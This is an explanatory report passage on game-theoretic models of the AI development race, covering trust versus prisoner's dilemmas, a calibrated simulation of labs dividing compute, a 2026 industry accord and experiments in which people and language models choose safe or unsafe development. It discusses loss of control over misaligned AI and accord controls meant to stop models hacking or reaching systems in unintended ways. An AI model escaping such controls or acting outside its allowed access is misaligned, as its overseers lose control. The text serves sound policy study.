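With a 10 percent chance of arrival per round, c needs to be only a tenth as large as in the one-shot game. A country that breaks the agreement gets a head start for just one round and then almost certainly faces the consequences of a full race. This threat works only if each country can see a violation before the next round. Real people also may not respond to incentives as the theory assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option even at the highest level of private risk.

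### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The disagreement over this label affects how to design an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would break the agreement even if it were sure its rival would comply, so the agreement needs penalties. In a trust game, the agreement only needs to give each state enough reassurance that its rival will comply.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, published on LessWrong in August 2026, responds to two people who argue that no agreement could hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the incentive to break out of any arms control deal would be too strong. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent, because a state that holds back can't retaliate after its rival builds a superintelligence.

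In the post's game, pausing means not building. If neither side builds, nothing happens and each gets zero. Let g be the gain from winning safely, d the loss from doom and q the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. Building alone pays (1 − q)·g − q·d, which is no better than a mutual pause if

q ≥ g/(g + d)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

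This formula does not include either side's chance of winning a two-way race or the harm of losing one, because a side that builds while its rival pauses is certain to come first. The logistic thresholds do depend on the lead, because a paused rival in that model is still a competitor. Since the harm of losing is absent from the formula, the post argues against Ash that even intense fear of defeat cannot turn the trust game into a prisoner's dilemma.

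The worse losing is, though, the harder the trust game can be to solve. Suppose q is 15 percent, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. A side should pause if it is at least 63 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it has to be 77 percent sure. So Ash's worry about a secret project still matters, but as a problem of verification, which the post also calls the hard part.

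One reply to the post questions the size of d/g. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging might think a safe win would let them live more or less forever instead of dying. For that leader, g could be as large as d, which would bring the threshold back to 50 percent.

A mutual pause can be stable in all three models, but they differ in what counts as a pause and in how much risk each side controls. The figures in the logistic row are for parity and σ = 0.1.

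| Model | What holding back means | Risk added by racing if the rival holds back | Risk added if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | Slower, fully safe development that can still win | 12.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Abraham and colleagues | Slower development that can still win | All of it | None |
| *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Not building | All of it | None |

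Katzke and Futerman had already called the race a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They start from the assumptions of people who want to race, above all that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and losing control of such a system would threaten the state that built it. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint against a racing rival 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it is only about 11 percent confident that its rival will too. This supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect, but the threshold is low because they value mutual restraint at 10. At parity and C = 2, the logistic model requires 79 percent confidence.

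*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper by Root (2026), begins from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. In this model too, adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### When the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that none of this helps once a race is under way. In Tan's model, each side decides when to deploy AGI, and competition pushes deployment earlier until going first is no better than going second. A catastrophe would harm both sides equally, so the harm cancels out of that comparison. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't delay deployment and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan proposes closing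 this region by dividing the prize or by making the side that deploys liable for the damage.

This contradicts the hope that growing fear of catastrophe will lead states to pause. Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing, because Abraham and colleagues model countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's model assumes the rival is already accelerating. The two models agree about that situation, since c also cancels in the RAND game when the rival accelerates. The cancellation is incomplete in the logistic model because a careful side could still win and prevent the catastrophe, but at parity and σ = 0.1, C must reach 8.86 for that chance to make pausing the better choice.

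The main question is therefore whether a rival will race regardless of what the state does. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a state should do if it is certain of this, but calls such certainty unrealistic. Racing gives the rival a reason to race too, and a state that holds back can still use diplomacy or deterrence.

The same paper starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racing rival 0. It lowers mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, then racing alone to 3 because even the winner might not dominate the others. Mutual restraint then becomes an equilibrium, but only barely, because racing is still worth as much as restraint when the rival holds back and more when the rival races. A state has a positive reason to hold back only if racing alone is worth less than 3. That could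 be the case if a catastrophe is much worse than domination by a rival, a possibility the paper raises but sets aside.

A model in which the sides keep responding to each other gives some support to both views. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change their speed at any moment, from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances steadily. A paused firm keeps its capability and can resume later. Capability already ahead of safety stays dangerous during the pause until safety catches up. Besides racing and stopping, the firms can "pace", advancing no faster than safety once they are level with it.

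The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond to current capabilities and safety. When the hazard from outrunning safety is low, the only such equilibrium is racing. At intermediate hazards, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high hazards only pacing is. The middle range exists even though the firms can choose any speed. Trust can therefore be a problem in a race that unfolds over time, but it is not one in the one-shot logistic race when the sides can choose any level of safety. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

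### How costly do states think a catastrophe would be?

All the thresholds depend on how large governments believe C is. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising and that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures, polls in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They also point to the government AI safety institutes founded since then.

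This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't measure C, which compares a catastrophe with the value of winning. A government can worry more about AI and also put a higher value on winning. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025, which *Against racing to AGI* cites, has "Winning the Race" in its title.

The behavior of states and labs doesn't reveal C either. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) separates the fact that people are racing from the claim that racing is in their interest. She compares the racers to champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. In the logistic model, states may also race out of mistrust. At parity with σ = 0.1, two states may race because they put C below 1.59, or because they put it at 5 and neither trusts the other to stop.

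## A calibrated simulation of labs dividing their compute

In the models so far, each side picks its safety level directly, and the numbers are illustrative. Gan instead models a decision labs really make, how to divide their computing power, and chooses parameters that reproduce a particular scenario. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule held every lab to the pace that is best for the three jointly, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent.

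The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. These numbers are judgments, so the simulation can't establish how likely a catastrophe is, but if the scenario is roughly right, it can show how much of the gap between 75 and 6 percent comes from competition.

### From compute to arrival dates

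At full speed, each lab uses 45 percent of its chips for serving customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. A lab's total compute doubles every six months regardless of how the lab uses it.

Quadrupling the compute in capability research only doubles its pace, so at a constant share, growing compute doubles the pace every 12 months. Research also speeds up as the models improve, because they help with it. If a lab keeps a fraction x of its compute in capability research, it arrives in month T, where

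√x·(2^(T/12) − 1) = √0.5·(2^(18/12) − 1)

The left-hand side is the amount of research that a lab with share x completes by month T. It has to equal the right-hand side, which is the amount that a lab at full speed completes in 18 months.

Cutting research from 50 to 25 percent of compute delays arrival by only about four months, to month 22.1. Cutting it to 0.06 percent, the share under the common rule, delays arrival to month 69. By then, the lab's compute has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than all the compute the lab had at the start. The slow path assumes that labs keep doubling their chips every six months for almost six years while hardly using them for capability research.

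### Why speed adds danger

The catastrophe in this model is a loss of control over a misaligned AI. The hazard is the chance per month that it happens, if it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = (danger of the current model + danger per step × speed)·e^(−S)

Using a capable model carries a risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each step up in capability. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both risks. With 5 percent of compute devoted to safety, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research at that rate cuts the risk at every later level of capability by about 64 percent.

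The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent. Three-quarters of this hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range, which a racing lab crosses in its last three months.

A month of delay lets safety knowledge build up before the most dangerous steps, but it also adds a month of exposure to the models already in use. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in H. For labs at 50 percent research, the extra knowledge lowers H by 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by 0.026, so V is about 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month (the two parts are rounded). V is much smaller for labs that are already slow, because their safety knowledge has removed most of the danger.

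The trade-off here differs from the safety tax in the earlier models. Every lab keeps 5 percent of its compute on safety, and a lab that races uses chips that would otherwise serve customers. Racing still leaves less time for safety research. This is close to the objection in *Against racing to AGI* that a fixed safety tax doesn't account for the knowledge that builds up over years.

### When a lab accepts a month of delay

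The labs compete for a prize, commercial leadership, which goes to lab n with probability

pₙ = e^(−κ·Tₙ)/(e^(−κ·T₁) + e^(−κ·T₂) + …)

This is the logistic rule for several contestants, with arrival dates in place of performance. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ, so at κ = 0.075 a lab with a year's lead has odds of 2.46 to 1. A lab a year ahead of two rivals wins with probability 2.46/(2.46 + 1 + 1), or 55 percent, compared with a third if all three were level.

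A lab's payoff is

(chance of no catastrophe)·e^(−r·T)·(B + Π·p)

The symbols are:

- N, the number of labs, which is 3;
- r, the rate at which a lab discounts later profits, 0.25 percent a month;
- Π, the value of the prize;
- B, what a surviving lab is worth without the prize;
- π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + N·B). Gan sets Π = 3B, so π is one half.

A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. Each lab carries 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the chance of no catastrophe is e to the power of minus the labs' average H.

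Now suppose that one of several level labs speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. Its payoff changes in three ways, to a close approximation for small changes:

- It loses V/N, because its own hazard rises by V and it is one of N labs.
- It gains r, because it receives its profits a month sooner.
- Its chance of the prize rises by κ·p·(1 − p). At p = 1/N, this adds κ·(N − 1)·π/N to its payoff, as a fraction of the total.

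The lab prefers to wait if the loss is at least as large as the gains:

V/N ≥ r + κ·(N − 1)·π/N

Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

With the baseline numbers, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Racing labs speed up until V rises to this level, which happens when 50 percent of their compute goes to research.

Under a common rule, all the labs arrive a month earlier or later together, so no lab's odds of winning change. The whole increase in hazard counts, and the condition for waiting is therefore V ≥ r, or 0.25 percent a month. A racing lab accepts a month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times that much hazard.

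### Racing and the common rule

Gan solves the model for several cases:

| Case | Research share | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Steepness halved | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Steepness doubled | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Prize awarded regardless of speed (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
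| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Halving the steepness of the logistic curve lowers the risk almost as much as a common rule that may delay arrival by up to a year. Doubling it has less effect, because labs that already put half their compute into research can't speed up much more. Their research share stops at 95 percent only because the other 5 percent is reserved for safety, so no compute is left for customers.

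No real lab could run that way for long, because customers help pay for the chips. In the model, customers add nothing to a lab's payoff, so a lab loses nothing by giving them up. The 95 percent figures are better read as "as fast as possible" than as predictions about budgets.

The common rule isn't the best outcome for society either. It maximizes the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe or by waiting almost six years for more capable AI.

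### Two labs or five

In the baseline model, adding a lab makes every lab race harder. Each lab then takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard it creates and has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize also becomes a smaller share of the industry's value, but not by enough to cancel these effects. The value a month must have for a lab to wait rises from 5.0 percent with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

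This calculation assumes that total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each lab is one and a half times as dangerous when there are two as when there are three. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the effect of competition, but an extra lab training its own frontier model would more plausibly add to the total hazard.

If each lab's hazard is fixed instead, the incentive to race peaks at three labs and then weakens. By an original calculation from Gan's formulas, each lab would put about a third of its compute into research if there were two labs or five, and more if there were three. The risk would still rise with the number of labs, from about 55 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 87 percent with five, because there are more places where control can fail. Risk also rises with the number of labs in the baseline, but there the race speeds up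 as well.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In their model, faster development does take resources from safety, because firms divide scarce resources between the two. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry as a whole devotes more of it to speed, and the risk of doom if AGI arrives goes up. Their result is about breaking up an industry, whereas Gan's is about new entrants, because each new lab in Gan's model brings its own compute.

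Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. That can't happen in Gan's model, where a catastrophe gives a lab a payoff of zero, as when C = 0 in the earlier models. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. They conclude that mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some environments. The example of the public developer shows why counting labs isn't enough, since the effect of a new lab also depends on how careful it is.

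### One lab slows down

If a single lab limits research to the common-rule share of 0.06 percent of its compute, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction if all three labs did so. The proportion is similar for a milder limit of 10 percent, which lowers the risk to 68 percent if one lab adopts it and to 52 percent if all three do.

Most of the reduction in risk comes from the restrained lab. If its rivals stayed at 50 percent research, the risk would still fall to 61 percent. The rivals also cut their research to 35 percent, which removes the other four points. They slow down because one competitor is effectively gone, which raises each rival's chance of winning the prize from a third to nearly a half, so another month of head start increases its expected winnings by a smaller proportion.

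Rivals slow down after a small cut by one lab only if Π/B is greater than N·(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. In the baseline both equal 3, so rivals don't respond to a small cut, only to larger ones.

The restrained lab pays heavily for this, as its own chance of winning drops from 33 percent to about 1 percent. To see what it is up against, suppose that labs could choose only between 50 and 0.06 percent research. One lab's payoffs, in multiples of B, are then:

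| | Both rivals slow | Both rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slow | 1.59 | 0.34 |
| Lab races | 2.24 | 0.48 |

These are original calculations from the payoff formula. Racing gives a lab a higher payoff in both columns, and also when one rival races and the other doesn't. But if all three race, each gets less than a third of what it would get if all three went slowly. The simulated race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and a pledge to go slowly would fail even if every lab trusted the others to keep it.

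### Publishing everything

Gan finds two arrangements that slow labs to the coordinated pace. One is a binding rule, and the other is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately, so that all of them work from one shared frontier. With a shared frontier, the pace depends on the labs' average research share, and they all arrive at the same time.

When one lab adds research, it raises the average by 1/N of the amount added, which brings forward every lab's arrival and raises the shared hazard in the same proportion. The lab doesn't gain on its rivals, so the prize no longer gives it a reason to speed up. It compares all of the extra hazard with all of the time saved, which gives the same condition as the common rule, V ≥ r. The labs' average research share falls to 0.06 percent without anyone enforcing a limit.

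Publishing the findings removes a lab's lead, whereas in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of disclosure, rivals only learn how far ahead a side is and can't use what it has built. Publication has to be immediate and complete, though. A lab that can hold back a result for six months has a six-month head start, and Gan notes that private research outside the shared frontier would restore the incentive to race.

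Foreign rivals and people who want to misuse the technology could also use anything the labs published, but the model includes neither group. Its only danger is loss of control by the labs themselves, so it leaves out one of the main arguments against open release.

### More safety research and a faster race

Gan fixes the safety share because of a quirk in the payoffs. As customers are worth nothing to a lab in the model, a lab that could choose its safety share would move all of its customers' chips into safety. Instead of solving that game, Gan imposes higher shares on every lab and lets them adjust their speed:

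| Compute on safety | Research when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Labs that spend 25 percent of their compute on safety learn about it only 1.6 times as fast as they would at 5 percent, because returns to safety compute diminish. If they kept research at 50 percent, the risk would fall to about 46 percent (an original calculation). It falls only to 54 percent because they move all their remaining compute into research, and this faster racing cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

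This is risk compensation, the effect that Modeling Cooperation described for safety breakthroughs. In the simple race at parity, it could cancel the whole benefit of a modest breakthrough. Here, when Gan makes safety research more productive instead of larger, it cancels only 26 to 34 percent of the gain. For example, a 25 percent improvement would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept the same pace, but they raise research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent.

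Labs speed up because waiting has become less useful. Each month of delay now produces more knowledge, but there is less danger left for that knowledge to remove. At 50 percent research, these two effects nearly balance, so a small fall in V pushes labs well beyond that share.

Labs also race faster when safety research is less productive, because they then learn too little by waiting. If productivity falls by a quarter, labs put 95 percent of their compute into research and the risk rises to 89 percent. Better safety research therefore speeds up the race only when productivity is near or above the baseline. In every case that Gan reports, the risk is lower when safety research is more productive, so the faster race is no reason to want safety research to go badly.

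### The White House accord

In late September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as the chipmaker Nvidia. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slowing capability development so that safety research could catch up, and other industry leaders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had voiced support.

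The accord itself doesn't mention pace. Its text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through clause by clause, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways;
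- an internal team that checks that these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The text has no penalties, but it leaves open making the four layers a legal requirement later. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path toward self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but leaves other questions unanswered. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

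In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still sets its own research share and gains as much as before from arriving early. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but wouldn't change that incentive. If the accord led every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the risk would be 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, it would be 4 percent.

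That comparison may understate the accord's benefits, since audits don't work mainly by moving chips into safety research, and good controls could make each model less dangerous directly. Suppose they halved the hazard at every level of capability. If labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 50 percent. But with less danger to avoid, racing labs would go as fast as they could, and the risk would be 57 percent by this report's own calculation. Such an accord would be worth having even though it made the race faster. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well monitoring and oversight work, so the size of the benefit remains unknown.

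A common rule would be harder to agree on. The labs would have to limit research jointly, and even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Gan suggests the law should distinguish standards for safety and pace from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim an exemption would be harmless. A rule would also need inspectors, since a lab that secretly exceeded its share would gain on the labs that complied.

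### How much depends on the fit

Gan fitted κ to make racing labs put half their compute into research, so the value of κ doesn't measure how much a head start matters in the AI market. At that share, discounting and the shared hazard explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent a month, and the contest has to account for the rest. If labs race for some other reason, such as overconfidence about safety, the fitted κ includes that effect too.

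The fit also determines only the product of κ and π, the prize share. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, κ would have to be 0.15, and a year's lead over two evenly matched rivals would give a 75 percent chance of winning instead of 55 percent. If the prize were three-quarters, κ would have to be 0.05 and the chance would be 48 percent. The baseline race is the same in all three cases.

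The assumed level of risk matters even more. Gan repeats the analysis with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The last two columns below are this report's own calculations from Gan's reported values of V.

| Assumed risk at full speed | V at 50% research | κ needed | Chance of winning with a year's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% a month | 0.075 | 55% |
| 25% | 1.7% a month | about 0.01 | 36% |
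| 10% | 0.63% a month | none fits | – |

In the 25 percent case, a year's lead barely raises a lab's chance of winning above the one in three it has without a lead. A lab that expects less danger will race for a smaller prize, so the contest matters less in the fitted model. Below a risk of about 11.8 percent, discounting and the shared hazard alone would lead labs to put more than 50 percent of their compute into research, and no value of κ fits. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. The surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier, but their estimates are close enough to the limit that the importance of the contest is an open question.

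Gan's headline result, that the contest accounts for over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first, by making the prize independent of speed, lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the common rule's 6 percent. But if each lab first counts all the hazard from its own research, instead of a third of it, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterward closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

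The two answers differ because the causes multiply. When a lab ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates, every reason to hurry, including the prize, has three times as much effect. Gan reports the average of the two orders, 65 percent, and the corresponding average in the lower-risk case is 44 percent. The two separate results are more useful for policy than the average because they show that either change alone would remove more than half of the baseline gap.

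The fit also fails for fast takeoffs, because no κ makes 50 percent research an equilibrium if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is spread over fewer months, so each month of delay adds more exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, the exposure at 50 percent research is 6.4 percent a month, compared with 2.6 percent in the baseline, while the benefit from extra knowledge hardly changes. Waiting is therefore worth less, and if κ stays at 0.075, labs race at 95 percent research and finish in seven months.

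This case is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's own forecasts for the period have medians of 9 to 18 months, which puts the baseline at the slow end. Despite the failure, competition still matters in a fast takeoff if κ is held fixed. The gap between racing and the common rule is then about as wide, and removing the contest first still closes 91 or 92 percent of it.

### When labs can respond to each other

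In Gan's model, each lab chooses its research share once and keeps it for the whole race, so the others can't respond if it breaks a pledge. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, can respond to each other, so they can keep to a safe pace without a binding rule if the danger is high enough.

These firms earn profits continuously instead of competing for a single prize. With capabilities A₁ and A₂, firm 1 earns e^(α·A₁ − β·A₂), where α measures how much its own capability helps and β how much its rival's hurts. Dividing this by the two firms' combined profits gives firm 1's share:

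1/(1 + e^(−(α + β)·(A₁ − A₂)))

So the logistic curve also appears here, with steepness α + β, but it gives each firm's share of the profits instead of its chance of winning. Total profits grow as the firms advance, because α is larger than β.

A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm is above it. Suppose that the two firms are level with each other and with the threshold, and that going above it brings a constant hazard λ. Racing forever increases each firm's profits at the rate α − β, while pacing increases them at only g·(α − β). Both firms do better by pacing if

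λ ≥ (1 − g)·(α − β)

For example, if safety advances at half the top speed and racing would increase profits by 4 percent a year, pacing is better for both firms once the hazard exceeds 2 percent a year. Pacing still may not be an equilibrium, because each firm might gain by pulling ahead.

The way both firms behave after one gains a lead can deter a firm from pulling ahead. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or the rival catches up with it. A lead is therefore temporary, and being above the threshold puts the leader's own future profits at risk. In Gan's model, by contrast, a lead lasts until the prize is awarded.

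Faster progress on safety research makes labs race harder in Gan's model, but it makes pacing easier to sustain in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Pacing becomes easier because, by the inequality above, firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth when g is higher. In Gan's model, no level of capability ever becomes completely safe, and more safety knowledge leaves less danger for a further delay to remove. Which effect dominates in practice depends on whether safety research can certify a given model as safe or only make every model somewhat less risky.

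They agree more closely about secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts and makes pacing harder to sustain. The White House accord gives outside auditors a role in checking each company's controls but does not require their results to be public, so rivals could remain unaware of a company's undeployed models.

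## Experiments with people and language models

The models so far assume that each side works out and plays its best reply to its rival. Two experiments from 2026 looked at what people and language models choose in a small AI race. Neither used a logistic curve to pick the winner, so the evidence on races with luck comes from older laboratory contests.

### The rules of the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han matched online participants in pairs and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. Each player ran a company in a technological race. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Each round also paid a few points:

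| Own choice | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps then won 100 points, worth £2. If the players tied, each got 50 points.

A winner could suffer a personal setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of ending with nothing. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers faced no such risk and kept their points from each round.

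The player who is ahead at the end always wins, so the game resembles the race of Armstrong and colleagues and can't show whether the logistic curve is right. Each player's risk also falls only on that player. In the logistic model, this is close to the case W = 1 and C = 0, where a rival's catastrophe is no worse for a side than a rival's safe win. The experiment can show how players respond to each other and to a lead, but not how they would weigh a disaster that harms both.

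### What the payoffs favor

The game is based on a theoretical one in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), where unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development. If the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the best behavior depends on the risk of a setback. Below a risk of 1 − 1/s, everyone does better if all are unsafe. Above 1 − 1/(3s), safe play is better for everyone and spreads through a population whose members copy the more successful players. Between these limits, everyone would do better if all were safe, but unsafe play spreads. For s = 1.5, the limits are 33 and 78 percent, so each of the experiment's three risk levels falls in a different range.

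The experiment's own payoffs also favor different behavior at each level. If players had to choose one action for the whole race, they would earn these average totals, by the formulas in the experimental paper:

| Own plan and rival's plan | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
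| Both unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10 percent, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, each player should match what the rival does, which makes the game a trust game like the one in the two-option model. By an original calculation from the table, a player at 60 percent should play safe only if they are at least 68 percent sure that the rival will too, while at 90 percent being 3 percent sure is enough.

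Real players could change their choice every round, so a player who always chose safety was easy to exploit. A single unsafe choice against such a rival gives a half-step lead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race at the 90 percent level, that choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback and raises a player's expected total from 59 to about 99. Rivals can protect themselves by copying the other player's last move, because they then answer an unsafe choice with one of their own and close the gap.

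At the 90 percent level, a player can even do better by staying behind. A player who starts safe against an always-unsafe rival and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind and keeps about 16.6 points without any risk. If the player were unsafe from the start, it would draw level but get only 6.8 points on average.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to be safer at the 90 percent level than at 60 percent, and a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to affect unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels, and their gamble choices did not predict how they played.

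The researchers added the 10 percent level later, and the share there was 64 percent. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that accounts for links within pairs and for traits such as nationality. The groups also differed in more than their level of risk. They played at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

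Players therefore responded much less to risk than the payoffs gave them reason to. The researchers also simulated a population whose members copy successful strategies. When copying strongly favors higher earnings, play is almost always unsafe up to a maximum risk of about 60 percent and almost always safe above it. To fit the experiment, they had to weaken this preference until a player would adopt a strategy worth 50 points more only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for one worth no more than the player's own.

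#### Responding to the rival

After the registered predictions failed, the researchers looked at how choices depended on the previous round. This analysis was exploratory, so its results are better treated as hypotheses for a new experiment than as confirmed findings.

Players' clearest tendency was to follow their rivals. The regression gives a coefficient of 0.61 (p = 0.002) for a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round. This coefficient acts on odds, as the lead does in the logistic win rule, so it multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by e^0.61, or about 1.8. That would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. The factor of 1.8 applies to players who had just been safe themselves and whose lead was average. For those who had just been unsafe, the factor is about 2.7.

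The estimate is weaker in the type of regression the researchers preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout. The coefficient there is 0.28 (p = 0.057), enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than responses to the last move.

#### Responding to a lead

The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is less robust. In the full regression, each step of lead reduces the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.30, p = 0.048). A player gains one step on a rival by making two more unsafe choices. But the coefficient applies only when both players were safe in the previous round, and it is not statistically significant if the regression leaves out each player's first choice.

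Adding up the relevant coefficients gives the effect in the other cases:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose unsafe again. In a simpler regression, where the lead has the same effect in every situation, that effect is close to zero and slightly positive. The paper's title therefore describes only what happened after a safe round.

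Because unsafe choices create leads, people who are inclined to be unsafe tend to get ahead and then stay unsafe. This can hide a tendency for players to become more cautious once they are ahead. Controlling for a player's first choice, a rough measure of how inclined they are to be unsafe, moves the estimates toward showing that tendency. A cleaner test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

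### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player game. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, and a separate program kept score. Before each choice, the model received a description of the race so far and the maximum risk.

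Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was close to them at 54 percent, while GPT-5-nano (17 percent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) were safer. The three Gemini models were less safe, at 73 to 83 percent. The models also differed in how they responded to risk, as the shares of unsafe choices for five of them show:

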